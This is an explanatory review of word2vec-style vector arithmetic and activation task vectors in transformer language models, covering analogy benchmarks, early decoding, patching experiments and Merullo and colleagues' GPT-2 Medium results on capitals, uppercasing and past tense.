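# Task vectors and word2vec-style vector arithmetic in transformer language models

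## Background: word offsets, transformer layers and prompts with examples

Language models sometimes find the capital of Poland by a step similar to addition. Partway through the computation, a vector (a long list of numbers) represents Poland. One component of the model adds a second vector to it, and the sum is close to the vector that represents Warsaw. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reported this for GPT-2 Medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper also reported that adding the same vector to the one for China moved it towards the one for Beijing.

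Such a vector is called a task vector. It is taken from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and it makes the model perform a task when a researcher puts it into a prompt with no examples of that task. Task vectors interest people who study the inner workings of language models because they suggest that part of a large, opaque computation may be equivalent to an operation that can be written in one line. Researchers disagree about how often this is true and whether "addition" is the right description.

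The idea is older than the models. It goes back to 2013 and to a much simpler way of turning words into vectors.

### Word vectors and the offset rule

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced two methods in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, now known together as word2vec, that learn word vectors from plain text by predicting words. The continuous bag-of-words method averages the vectors of the words around a gap to predict the missing word. The skip-gram method predicts the neighbouring words from a given word. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Each word has a single vector, called a static embedding, which is the same in every sentence. Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that such a vector cannot separate two meanings that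 share a spelling.

Shortly before, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, had noticed something odd in the word vectors of an older type of neural network. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector: apple minus apples was close to car minus cars. That gives a rule for questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". Compute

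$$y = b - a + c$$

and answer with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $y$. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

For example, suppose four words have these invented two-number vectors: France (2, 1), Paris (2, 4), Poland (5, 1) and Warsaw (5, 4.2). Paris minus France is (0, 3), which is called the offset. Adding the offset to Poland gives (5, 4). Warsaw is only 0.2 away from this sum, while Poland and Paris are each 3 away, so the rule returns Warsaw. Poland is the query word, the word to which the relation applies, and Warsaw is the answer word.

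In the strict sense, an offset is one fixed vector that is added to the vector of every query word. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) accordingly defines a linear analogy as an invertible map that sends $x$ to $x + r$, with the same $r$ for every pair. Because the map is invertible, it sends different vectors to different points. Bolivia and Peru share the answer "Spanish", so at most one of them can land exactly on the vector for "Spanish". The method may still get both right, since it picks the word nearest to each point, and two points can have the same nearest word. Still, it best suits one-to-one relations, in which each query word has one answer and each answer belongs to one query word, as with countries and capitals.

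### How well the rule works, and a catch in the scoring

The first test, by Mikolov and colleagues, had 8,000 grammatical questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?". Their best vectors answered 39.6% of them correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. The word2vec paper introduced a larger set, usually called the Google analogy test, with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 numbers each, learned from 6 billion words of news text, got 66.1% of the semantic questions and 65.1% of the syntactic ones right. Only exact matches counted, so a synonym of the right word was marked wrong. Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. A single offset such as Paris minus France evidently contains much more than the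 "capital of" relation, and averaging removes some of the excess.

An average over relations says little about any one of them. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, observed that two categories of the Google test cover the same capital-and-country relation and together make up 56.72% of its semantic questions. They built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. A model of the GloVe type, a rival of word2vec that works from co-occurrence counts, scored 80.4% on the Google test in their hands and 28.5% on BATS. They also tested vectors that they made by compressing a table of co-occurrence counts. Some of the results, for counts taken within three words on either side, were these:

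| Relation | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens, Greece | 77 |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71 |
| Infinitive to participle | follow, following | 71 |
| Comparative | strong, stronger | 61 |
| Binary opposites | up, down | 33 |
| Country and language | Bolivia, Spanish | 28 |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 25 |
| Adjective to noun in -ness | same, sameness | 13 |
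| Whole and part | car, engine | 3 |
| Noun plus -less | life, lifeless | 0 |
| Animal and shelter | fox, den | 0 |

The well-known pair "king" and "queen" belongs to a relation for which word offsets worked a quarter of the time. A one-to-one structure isn't enough for success either. The relation between "life" and "lifeless" scored zero, even though its words pair off as neatly as countries and capitals do.

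However, the search for the nearest word leaves out the three words in the question, as the word2vec paper mentions in a parenthesis. When Linzen (2016) included them, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the word nearest to $b - a + c$ was the query word $c$ itself in 93% of cases and $b$ in another 5%. For a question about the capital of Poland, the nearest word would therefore usually be "Poland".

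A bad offset can still give the correct answer if the input words are excluded. If Paris moves from (2, 4) to (4, 2) in the toy example, the offset becomes (2, 1), which points mostly sideways, and adding it to Poland gives (7, 2). The closest word to that point is Poland, at a distance of 2.2, while Warsaw is just under 3.0 away. Excluding the three input words makes Warsaw the answer, because it was already near Poland.

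Linzen therefore compared the rule with simpler ones. Returning the nearest neighbour of the query word, with no offset, solved 70% of the plural questions. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%. Over all categories, the full rule reached 60% and the no-offset baseline about 24%, so the offset does contribute, though much less than the headline figure suggests. The rule was also much better at finding the country for a well-known capital (90%) than the capital for a country (53%), which is the direction of the Poland question. Reversing a question only flips the sign of the offset, so a test that measured only the offset should give similar scores both ways.

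Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on BATS with publicly released GloVe and word2vec vectors, allowing the input words as answers, and again the result was usually the query word. With the input words barred, accuracy fell as the distance between the answer word and the query word increased. In one example, they isolated the effect of the offset by keeping the query word "marry" and the wanted answer "remarry" fixed and varying only the example pair. The pair "acquire" and "reacquire" produced "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" produced "betrothed", and "discover" and "rediscover" produced "marrying". Of ten such pairs, only "apply" and "reapply" produced "remarry". Since the distance from "marry" to "remarry" stayed the same, these failures must come from differences between the pairs' offsets.

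Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why the query word keeps winning. Write $o = b - a$ for the offset of the example pair and $o' = d - c$ for the true offset from the query word $c$ to its answer $d$. Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of the right answer splits into three terms:

$$(c + o) \cdot d = c \cdot d + o \cdot o' + o \cdot c$$

The term $c \cdot d$ measures how alike Poland and Warsaw are, which has nothing to do with the relation. The term $o \cdot c$ is the same for every candidate answer. Only $o \cdot o'$ measures whether the two offsets agree, and in word2vec it was almost always smaller than $c \cdot d$. For word vectors of length one, the right answer beats the query word only if $o \cdot o'$ is larger than $1 - c \cdot d$. When the two offsets are equally long, that amounts to a cosine above 0.5, or an angle under 60 degrees.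 The average cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured were 0.295 for inflections such as plurals, 0.198 for encyclopedic relations such as capitals, and 0.031 for lexical ones such as synonyms. Offsets that weakly parallel cannot carry the query word all the way to its answer. Accuracy on inflections duly fell from 68.6% to 9.9% once the input words were allowed. (Encyclopedic relations stayed near 20%, perhaps because some of their correct answers are input words: snow is white and so is sugar.)

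A cosine of 0.2 is small but can still be meaningful if it exceeds what unrelated pairs produce, so instead of dismissing the regularities as an illusion, they compared true pairs with shuffled ones, such as France with Beijing and China with Paris. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 means that true offsets are always more parallel than shuffled ones. In word2vec, inflections scored 0.851, but encyclopedic relations scored only 0.559. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling lowered the average cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170. Most of the common direction in these relations therefore leads from one class of words to another, such as from countries to capitals, and only a small part identifies the right capital. Any vector extracted from a transformer and labeled "capital of" is ambiguous in the same way.

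### Why co-occurrence counts could produce offsets

Nothing in the training of word2vec rewards parallel offsets, so their appearance needs an explanation. Most accounts start from pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which for two words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Allen and Hospedales (2019) proved in *Analogies Explained* that if word vectors factorise a table of PMI values, so that their dot products reproduce its entries, the offsets follow, up to explicit error terms. To see the intuition, suppose "mayor" is five times as likely near Paris as near France, and also five times as likely near Warsaw as near Poland. If the ratios match like this for every word in the vocabulary, taking logarithms turns equal ratios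 into equal differences, so Paris minus France equals Warsaw minus Poland.

That leaves open why the ratios should match. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive it from a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, written as +1 and −1. With two attributes, royal and female, king is (+1, −1), man (−1, −1), woman (−1, +1) and queen (+1, +1), and king − man + woman comes out as queen exactly. Their central assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, by multiplying the probability by its own factor. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

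$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \delta + \eta \cdot \alpha_i + \eta \cdot \alpha_j + \alpha_i^{\top} D\, \alpha_j$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attribute list of word $i$, $\delta$ is a constant, and $\eta$ and the diagonal matrix $D$ hold one number per attribute. Every term is linear in $\alpha_i$, so the best word vectors for this table are linear in the attributes, apart from a constant shift, and any parallelogram among attribute lists also appears among the vectors. Without the logarithm, longer vectors also depend on products of several attributes, which distorts the parallelograms. On Wikipedia text, the logarithmic table gave better analogies than the raw one.

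The account also explains an earlier, puzzling observation that analogies between masculine and feminine words still work when all co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen", are removed from the corpus. The model predicts this because the vector for "king" depends on its co-occurrences with words across the whole vocabulary, and very little on those with "queen".

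The theory requires all pairs in a relation to differ in the same attributes. Singular and plural pairs plausibly do, but it is much less clear that fox and den differ in the same attributes as bee and hive. If they don't, that would fit the zero in the table above, though Korchinski and colleagues do not make this argument. Their proof concerns vectors computed directly from co-occurrence counts. A transformer's vectors go through many further steps, and whether the offsets survive them is an empirical question.

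### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. It first looks up one static vector per token, much like the vectors word2vec produces. In GPT-2, these vectors work poorly for analogies. Fournier and colleagues also tested them, and encyclopedic relations scored 0.513 on the shuffling measure, barely above chance, with 1.4% accuracy on the ordinary analogy test. These are averages over ten relations, and capitals may score higher than the rest. Even so, if GPT-2 turns Poland into Warsaw by adding an offset, that offset was probably not already present in its input vectors.

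After the lookup, a stack of layers changes the vector at each position, and it does so only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this view, in which the running vector is called the residual stream. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position when it enters a layer, the layer computes

$$\tilde{x} = x + \textstyle\sum_h a_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x})$$

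where $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ and FFN is the feed-forward layer. (Most models also rescale the vector before each component takes it in, which these equations leave out.) GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so its final vector at any position is the starting vector plus 24 attention updates plus 24 feed-forward updates. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state.

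Attention heads move information between positions. The model predicts the answer to "What is the capital of Poland?" at the last position of the prompt, where the token is a colon or a question mark, so something has to bring Poland there from further back. At position $t$ a head adds

$$a_h = \textstyle\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, O V x_s$$

where the weights $A_{ts}$ set how much each earlier position $s$ contributes, and depend on the text. The value matrix $V$ and output matrix $O$ are fixed after training and determine what the head passes on. Their product can act on a hidden state by itself, outside any prompt. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, exploit this to run the Athens − Greece + China test on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta.

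A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, without access to the others. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It then adds the result to the stream. Merullo and colleagues call this result the FFN output vector and write it as $o$. The FFN output for Poland will generally differ from the output for China, because the inputs differ. The interesting claim is that the added vector is nearly the same for all countries, and so behaves like an offset. Addition alone is not evidence for this claim, because every transformer adds vectors at every layer by construction.

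Researchers use early decoding, also called the logit lens, to see which word scores highest partway through the computation. A model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix $E$, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Early decoding applies the same two steps to a hidden state from the middle of the stack. The result is often readable because all layers add to the same stream. For example, Poland may rank first at one layer and Warsaw at a later one. However, the next layer may use information in the hidden state that the output matrix ignores, so a state that decodes to nonsense can still carry the task.

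### Prompts with examples, and two ways to intervene

Most experiments on task vectors use in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. In one prompt, Merullo and colleagues ask for the capital of France, supply the answer Paris, and then ask for the capital of Poland. This is the same kind of analogy question used with word2vec, with France and Paris as the example pair and Poland as the query word. Their prompt for verbs gives only a pattern: "today I abandon, yesterday I abandoned, today I abolish, yesterday I". A zero-shot prompt contains the query word but no examples. With word2vec, a researcher subtracts and adds the vectors by hand. Nobody does this for a transformer, so if any step of its computation amounts to adding an offset, the model learned that step in training.

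Observing hidden states cannot establish that such a step causes the answer, so researchers also intervene on them. Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation recorded in another run. Adding keeps the original activation and adds a vector to it. The two methods can produce different answers. In the toy plane, China is at (8, 1) and Beijing is at (8, 4). If a researcher records the finished state of the Poland run, (5, 4), and patches it over China, the model answers Warsaw because the patch replaces the whole state, including the information about China. If the researcher instead adds the offset (0, 3) to China, the sum is (8, 4) and the model answers Beijing.

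If a researcher overwrites only the output of a feed-forward layer, the stream changes from $\tilde{x} + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x})$ to $\tilde{x} + o$, where $o$ comes from the other run. China remains in the stream because it is part of $\tilde{x}$. Merullo and colleagues test their vector with this kind of replacement, which removes one summand from the stream and adds another. Overwriting the whole state at the last token also leaves the query word intact, but at its own earlier position, where later attention heads can still fetch it. Such an experiment can succeed without any sum of the form "Poland plus capital-of" at the point of intervention, so its success is weaker evidence for an offset than it may seem.

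### Two meanings of "task vector"

The name has an older owner. Ilharco and colleagues coined it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for a difference of weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. They take a pre-trained model with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, train it further on task $t$ to get $\theta_{\text{ft}}^{t}$, and define

$$\tau_t = \theta_{\text{ft}}^{t} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

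Adding $\tau_t$ to the pre-trained weights gives back the further-trained model. Adding several such vectors gives one model that handles several tasks, and subtracting one moves the model away from its task. Analogies work in the same form as the word2vec rule: for a new task that stands to task A as task B stands to task C, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes the vector as $\tau_A + (\tau_B - \tau_C)$. The term is still used this way, for example in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), which attempts to improve on such weight arithmetic, and a search for "task vector" turns up both literatures.

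The two kinds of task vector have little in common beyond the arithmetic. For GPT-2 Medium, a weight difference has roughly 350 million entries and changes the model's behaviour on every later prompt. An activation task vector has 1,024 entries, acts at chosen positions during a single run, and leaves the weights unchanged. From here on, "task vector" means only the activation kind, taken from any component. A function vector is a task vector built by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads, chosen for their causal effect on the answer.

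## Reading the model's prediction layer by layer

Before changing anything inside a model, Merullo and colleagues applied early decoding after every layer, at the last position of the prompt, and recorded which word ranked first. If a model produces Warsaw by adding something to Poland, then Poland should be present at that position before the addition, and early decoding may reveal it.

The experiments used three tasks. The first asks for 248 capitals. The second lists a few coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. The answer has to start with a capital letter, so the model must turn "silver", for example, into "Silver". The third asks for the past tense of 1,567 verbs. Every prompt was one-shot, meaning that one solved example came before the query. That was enough to show the model that the answer should come straight away. Without the example, the trace for Poland in GPT-2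 Medium ended on "The", presumably the start of a full sentence such as "The capital of Poland is".

The models ranged in size from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion. Between them were larger versions of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

In GPT-2 Medium, neither word leads in the first 14 of the 24 layers. "Poland" takes first place at layer 15 and keeps it until "Warsaw" replaces it at layer 19. After that the top word stays the same up to the output. Merullo and colleagues describe these stages in a programmer's terms, with "capital of" as a function and Poland as its argument. First the model forms the argument, then it applies the function, and in the remaining layers the prediction is saturated, which means that the winner no longer changes. (Its probability still can.)

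A single trace could be a fluke, so they averaged over many prompts, using the reciprocal rank of a word:

$$\mathrm{RR}(w) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(w)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rank}(w)$ is the position of $w$ when all the words in the vocabulary are sorted by score, so $1/\mathrm{rank}(w)$ is 1 for the top word, 0.5 for the second, and 0.001 for the thousandth. At each layer they averaged this reciprocal separately for the query word and the answer word, over the prompts that the model answered correctly. The query word's curve rises and then falls. The answer word's curve starts to climb as the query word's falls, so the two cross in an X. This pattern appeared in all three tasks and in most of the models.

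Reciprocal rank limits what we can learn from the X in two ways. First, it is sensitive only near the top of the list. When a word climbs from rank 5,000 to rank 50, its reciprocal rank rises only from 0.0002 to 0.02, so a curve can look flat while the rankings change a lot. Second, the X shows averages, which may not describe any individual prompt. An average of 0.5 could mean that the query word ranked second on every prompt, or that it ranked first on half of them and very low on the rest.

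### When the prompt already contains the answer

The query word may surface only because it appears in the question, near the position where the readings are taken. Merullo and colleagues made a useful comparison by putting the answer into the prompt as well, so that the model could find "Warsaw" in the text instead of recalling it from training. The question still mentioned Poland, and the right answer was still Warsaw, but the X disappeared.

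So a country name in the question isn't enough to produce the pattern. A natural explanation is that attention heads can copy "Warsaw" from earlier in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to compute it from the country. The coloured objects task also fits this explanation. Its prompt contains the colour, but in lowercase, so the model still has to convert "silver" to "Silver", and the crossing is between those two spellings.

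The curves alone do not rule out a more mundane explanation. A prompt that contains "Warsaw" probably raises the score of "Warsaw" at many layers, which could hide a crossing even if the model went through the same steps as before. Merullo and colleagues also removed feed-forward layers from the model, which tests more directly whether recall and copying use different mechanisms.

### Is the pattern limited to one-to-one relations?

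An appendix to the paper reports tests of six more relations on GPT-2 Medium, three of which are one-to-one. The claim that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations comes from this appendix.

The best evidence for that claim comes from two relations that are not one-to-one: country to language, and person's name to nationality. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was 71.2% on the first and 73.2% on the second, yet neither showed the pattern. Something about the relations themselves must matter, because lack of knowledge can't explain the result at that accuracy, and country names such as "Poland" are readable in this model when the question is about capitals. Many countries share Spanish, and many names share a nationality, which makes a fixed offset harder to apply but, as with word2vec, doesn't rule it out.

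The appendix is inconsistent about noun plurals. Plurals are as close to one-to-one as ordinary vocabulary gets, and they were among the easiest relations for the static word vectors of the previous decade. The appendix text counts all three one-to-one relations as showing the pattern, but the caption under the plots describes the result for plurals as mostly negative. If the caption is right, being one-to-one is not enough for a relation to show the pattern.

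The six relations are only weak evidence for the rule. On the reading of the caption most favourable to the rule, two of the three one-to-one relations show the pattern and none of the other three do. If we assigned two positive results at random among six relations, both would fall in the one-to-one group one time in five. The relations also differ in other ways, such as how common the answer words are and how many different answers are possible, which weakens the evidence further. The three main tasks help a little, because capital cities and capital letters are roughly one-to-one, as are most past tenses. But these tasks were not selected to test the rule, and they include no many-to-one task for comparison.

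The appendix seems to contain two good counterexamples to the idea that models *always* recall facts this way. A reasonable guess about why, based on one small model, is that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations.

X could also be missing for a reason that has little to do with the shape of the relation. The model might work out the answer at the position of the query word and then move it to the end of the prompt, so the last position would never need to hold "Bolivia". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. For each relation, they trained a separate linear map from the hidden state at the last token of a name to the answer's row of the output matrix, then tested it on names left out of the training. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, the maps worked far better than chance, and best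 at about 50 to 80% of the model's depth. On an established set of facts drawn from Wikipedia, the right answer ranked first among all tokens 53 to 55% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. GPT-2 Medium gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at 63 to 79% of its depth. If it resembles these newer models, "Warsaw" may already be available at the word "Poland" by then. But the results for pretrained models are correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't prove that the model itself extracts the answer there.

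### The same readings on newer models

Several groups have since taken similar readings on newer models. Some again found that the prediction develops in stages, sometimes more than in the earlier work.

Yang, Li and colleagues (*Internal Chain-of-Thought*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B two-step tasks, such as "name the capital, in lower case", so that France leads to "paris". Their prompts had five examples and never showed the intermediate result. At the last position, "Paris" peaked in the middle layers and "paris" overtook it in later ones. This is the same X pattern, with the first step's answer acting as the query word of the second. They report the same succession across fifteen tasks. They built these tasks from distinctly different kinds of steps, so results this clear may be less common in ordinary questions.

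Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found a less uniform pattern in Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first and the Spanish word after it. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the model produced correct years with no readable trace of the director. Even two similar arithmetic tasks, adding 10 and doubling or adding 100 and doubling, differed in how readable the intermediate result was. The averages concealed a split between examples. In 82% of them, the intermediate result was either barely detectable, with a peak reciprocal rank below 0.1, or clearly detectable, at 0.5 or above. The search covered all token positions in the query, not only the last, so it should have detected the director if the name was readable at an earlier position.

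They then asked what separates the two kinds of task. For each task, they fitted a single offset from the input vector of the query word to the output vector of the final answer. The better this offset fitted, the less the intermediate result showed, with an $r^2$ of 0.65 across the 12 tasks that had enough correct examples. The correlation fell to 0.30 when they decoded the hidden states with a different method, so its size is uncertain. Still, it suggests that failing to see an intermediate result is poor evidence against addition, since a model may not need to compute that result if a single offset can produce the final answer.

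The word that surfaces before the answer can also be the relation word rather than the query word. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) read the last position of Llama-3.2-3B on prompts such as "The official religion in Thailand is". At layer 16, the top word was the relation word, here "religion", or a synonym in 43.3% of the English prompts. Correct answers became most frequent around layer 21. Following earlier work on factual recall, Lu and colleagues interpret this as the relation reaching the end of the prompt first, after which the model uses it to extract the answer. That is nearly the reverse of the GPT-2 account, in which the country arrives first and the relation then acts on it. The models differ, but so do the prompts, which here were plain sentences without a solved example and had the relation word near the start. Nobody has shown which difference matters. When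 Lu and colleagues placed five examples before prompts in other languages, the relation word surfaced more often, so adding examples is not enough to restore the "Poland first" order.

All of these studies use plain early decoding, which applies the final output matrix to earlier layers even though it was trained only on the last. The vectors in earlier layers may be organised differently, and Lu and colleagues call the method questionable there. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses a refinement called the tuned lens. Before decoding, it passes each hidden state through a linear map plus a constant, learned separately for each layer to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top words after the first layer came from the ten most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the" and commas,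 compared with about a third of the final predictions. One-token answers to factual questions first reached the top around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia and layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B.

The answer therefore still appears late when read with the tuned lens, which is a better tool. But the tuned lens is poorly suited to testing whether the appearance of "Poland" also holds up. It is trained to predict the model's final output, and this training pushes it to decode a state that holds Poland as "Warsaw" if it can.

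### A readable word may not be a used one

Decoding a word from an early layer is correlational, and later layers may not use that word. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives the clearest example so far, in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google. The study combined readings with edits, and many of the readings used a lens that accounts for how a small change at a given layer affects the output on average.

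One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the last position, the readings show "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin", which looks just like the trace for Poland. But across their two-step questions, edits to the state or country at that position showed that the model does not use it there, even though the readings alone suggest that it gets Austin from Texas at that position. The state or country mattered at the city name instead. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" could change the answer to Sacramento, and edits of this kind succeeded 92 to 98% of the time.

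The lens can also fail to show information that the model uses. For opposites and translations, the query word ranked only around 200th in the lens's output at layer 4, even at that word's own position. Yet when Zahedi and colleagues copied the whole hidden state from a prompt with a different query word, the model gave the new word's answer in 80% of cases for opposites and 88% for translations. Words with many dictionary senses were harder to read with the lens than words with few, while country names were easy. Common nouns tend to have several senses, which may partly explain why plurals looked so poor in GPT-2 Medium, although that result came from a different lens and model.

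Zahedi and colleagues also tested simple capital questions, with five examples in the prompt. Copying the hidden state for Japan over the one for Russia changed the answer to "Tokyo" at every layer up to 21, but left it as "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards. By then, the later positions already held the information needed to produce the answer. Zahedi and colleagues take this information to be the capital itself, but the experiment would give the same result if those positions held only the country and the model computed the capital afterwards. The addition account of GPT-2 requires the second explanation, because Poland must already be represented at the last position when the model adds the relation vector. The readings at layers 15 to 18 are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with "Poland" playing no part in producing "Warsaw", just as "Texas" played no part in producing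 "Austin".

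## Moving a relation vector into unrelated text

If GPT-2 Medium turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector for "capital of", then adding the same vector to "China" should produce "Beijing", even in a text unrelated to capitals. Merullo and colleagues tested this by taking a vector from one run of the model and inserting it into another.

### The procedure

The vector comes from the prompt that gives Paris as the capital of France and then asks about Poland. At the last position, "Poland" still ranks first after the attention heads of layer 19 add their outputs. Then the feed-forward layer adds its output, which moves "Warsaw" to first place. Merullo and colleagues recorded this output vector and called it $o_{\text{city}}$. They got $o_{\text{upper}}$ the same way from a prompt in which "brown" becomes "Brown", and $o_{\text{past}}$ from one in which "abolish" becomes "abolished".

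They then needed a prompt that brings a country to the last position without hinting at capitals, and used repetitive nonsense: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model picks up the pattern and predicts "China". On a second run, they discarded whatever the feed-forward layers computed in layers 18 to 23, the last six, and used $o_{\text{city}}$ in each of them instead. Write $\tilde{x}_{18}$ for the residual stream after the attention step of layer 18, and $a_l$ for the summed output of the attention heads in layer $l$. The final state is then

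$$x_{\text{final}} = \tilde{x}_{18} + 6\,o_{\text{city}} + \sum_{l=19}^{23} a_l$$

With this change, "Beijing" climbed to first place.

The formula contains six copies of a vector that layer 19 added only once in the Poland run. Merullo and colleagues found that replacing several layers at a time seemed necessary. They suspect that the model normally spreads the addition over several layers, each moving the stream part of the way. Alternatively, one copy may be too short to overcome "China", which the repeated pattern strongly promotes. Putting one copy, scaled to six times its length, into a single layer would help distinguish these explanations.

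*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) compared task vectors extracted from activations with task vectors found by training, in four Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Injecting the extracted vectors at several places did not improve their performance, while the trained vectors worked well when injected this way. The extracted vectors were not FFN outputs, so this result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-2, but it suggests that not all task vectors need to be injected at several layers.

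### How often the right answer came out

| Task | Average rank before | Average rank after | Answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 10 | 3 | 21.3% | 37% |
| Uppercasing | 5 | – | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7 | 3 | 7.8% | 19% |

Merullo and colleagues also tested each vector on a different kind of word from the one it came from. For US states and their capitals, the average rank improved from 17th to 4th. For irregular verbs, it improved from 6th to 3rd, about the same as for the regular verbs in the table. The improvement on irregular verbs suggests that $o_{\text{past}}$, which came from the regular verb "abolish", does more than promote words ending in "-ed", since that would not have helped with forms such as "went".

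The ranks in the table are converted from the mean reciprocal rank, so a few first places can improve them a lot. For world capitals, the mean reciprocal rank after the transplant is about 1/3. The 21.3% of cases in first place contribute 0.213, which leaves about 0.12 for the rest, as if each ranked sixth or seventh. The past tense has the same average rank of 3 with far fewer first places, so its answers must often rank just below first. In that task the vector has a reliable effect, but it is seldom strong enough to change what the model would write.

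The right capital also starts surprisingly high, at around tenth of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens before any intervention, even though the prompt doesn't mention capitals. "Beijing" evidently ranks high because of its similarity to "China", and answer words had the same advantage in Linzen's tests of static word vectors. The transplant therefore accounts only for the move from 10th to 3rd.

A more practical test used ordinary questions about capitals with no solved example. GPT-2 Medium answers only 5.6% of these correctly, and adding $o_{\text{city}}$ raised this to 33.0%. In the trace for Poland, "Poland" is the top prediction from layer 18 to layer 22, and "The" overtakes it in the last layer. The model therefore has the country available but never converts it to the capital, which is the step a relation vector should help with. However, unlike the nonsense prompts, these prompts contain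 the words "capital of", so the model can also get the relation from the text. Some of the gain may also come from the vector making the model less likely to start a full sentence.

An offset should work in both directions, so subtraction is also a useful test. If adding $o_{\text{upper}}$ turns "brown" into "Brown", subtracting it from "Brown" should restore "brown". Letter case is an easy relation to reverse, though. A vector that raises the scores of capitalised words in general will lower them when its sign flips, and "brown" may then score highest only because it is the closest remaining word. Even a successful reversal would therefore not show that the relation between countries and their capital cities can be reversed the same way.

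### Where the transplant failed

The vector failed for about 37% of world capitals. Usually the country remained the top prediction, but sometimes the wrong city replaced it, such as Vienna for the capital of Armenia. For US states, the vector failed in only 20% of cases.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned a strong link between some countries and their capitals, especially countries that texts rarely mention. Later work makes this plausible. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two words of a pair occurred together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. A linear map was more likely to take the model from query word to answer word when the relation's pairs occurred together more often on average. That study compares whole relations, so it provides little evidence about Armenia in particular.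 A more direct test would prompt GPT-2 for each capital in the normal way and count the vector's failures only for the capitals that GPT-2 gets right.

The Vienna error also shows what a fixed vector can and cannot contribute. Leaving aside the rescaling before the output, the score of a word $w$ with output vector $E_w$ is

$$E_w \cdot x_{\text{final}} = E_w \cdot \tilde{x}_{18} + 6\,E_w \cdot o_{\text{city}} + \sum_{l=19}^{23} E_w \cdot a_l$$

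The middle term is the same whether the prompt contains China or Armenia. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of each word in the vocabulary, presumably a large one for capital cities. The other two terms have to single out Beijing among the capitals. If the stream holds too little information to link Armenia with Yerevan, another city with a large bonus can score higher. This fits the finding in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that feed-forward layers partly serve to boost many possible answers to a relation at once. It also resembles what Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec, where most of the shared direction led from countries to capitals in general.

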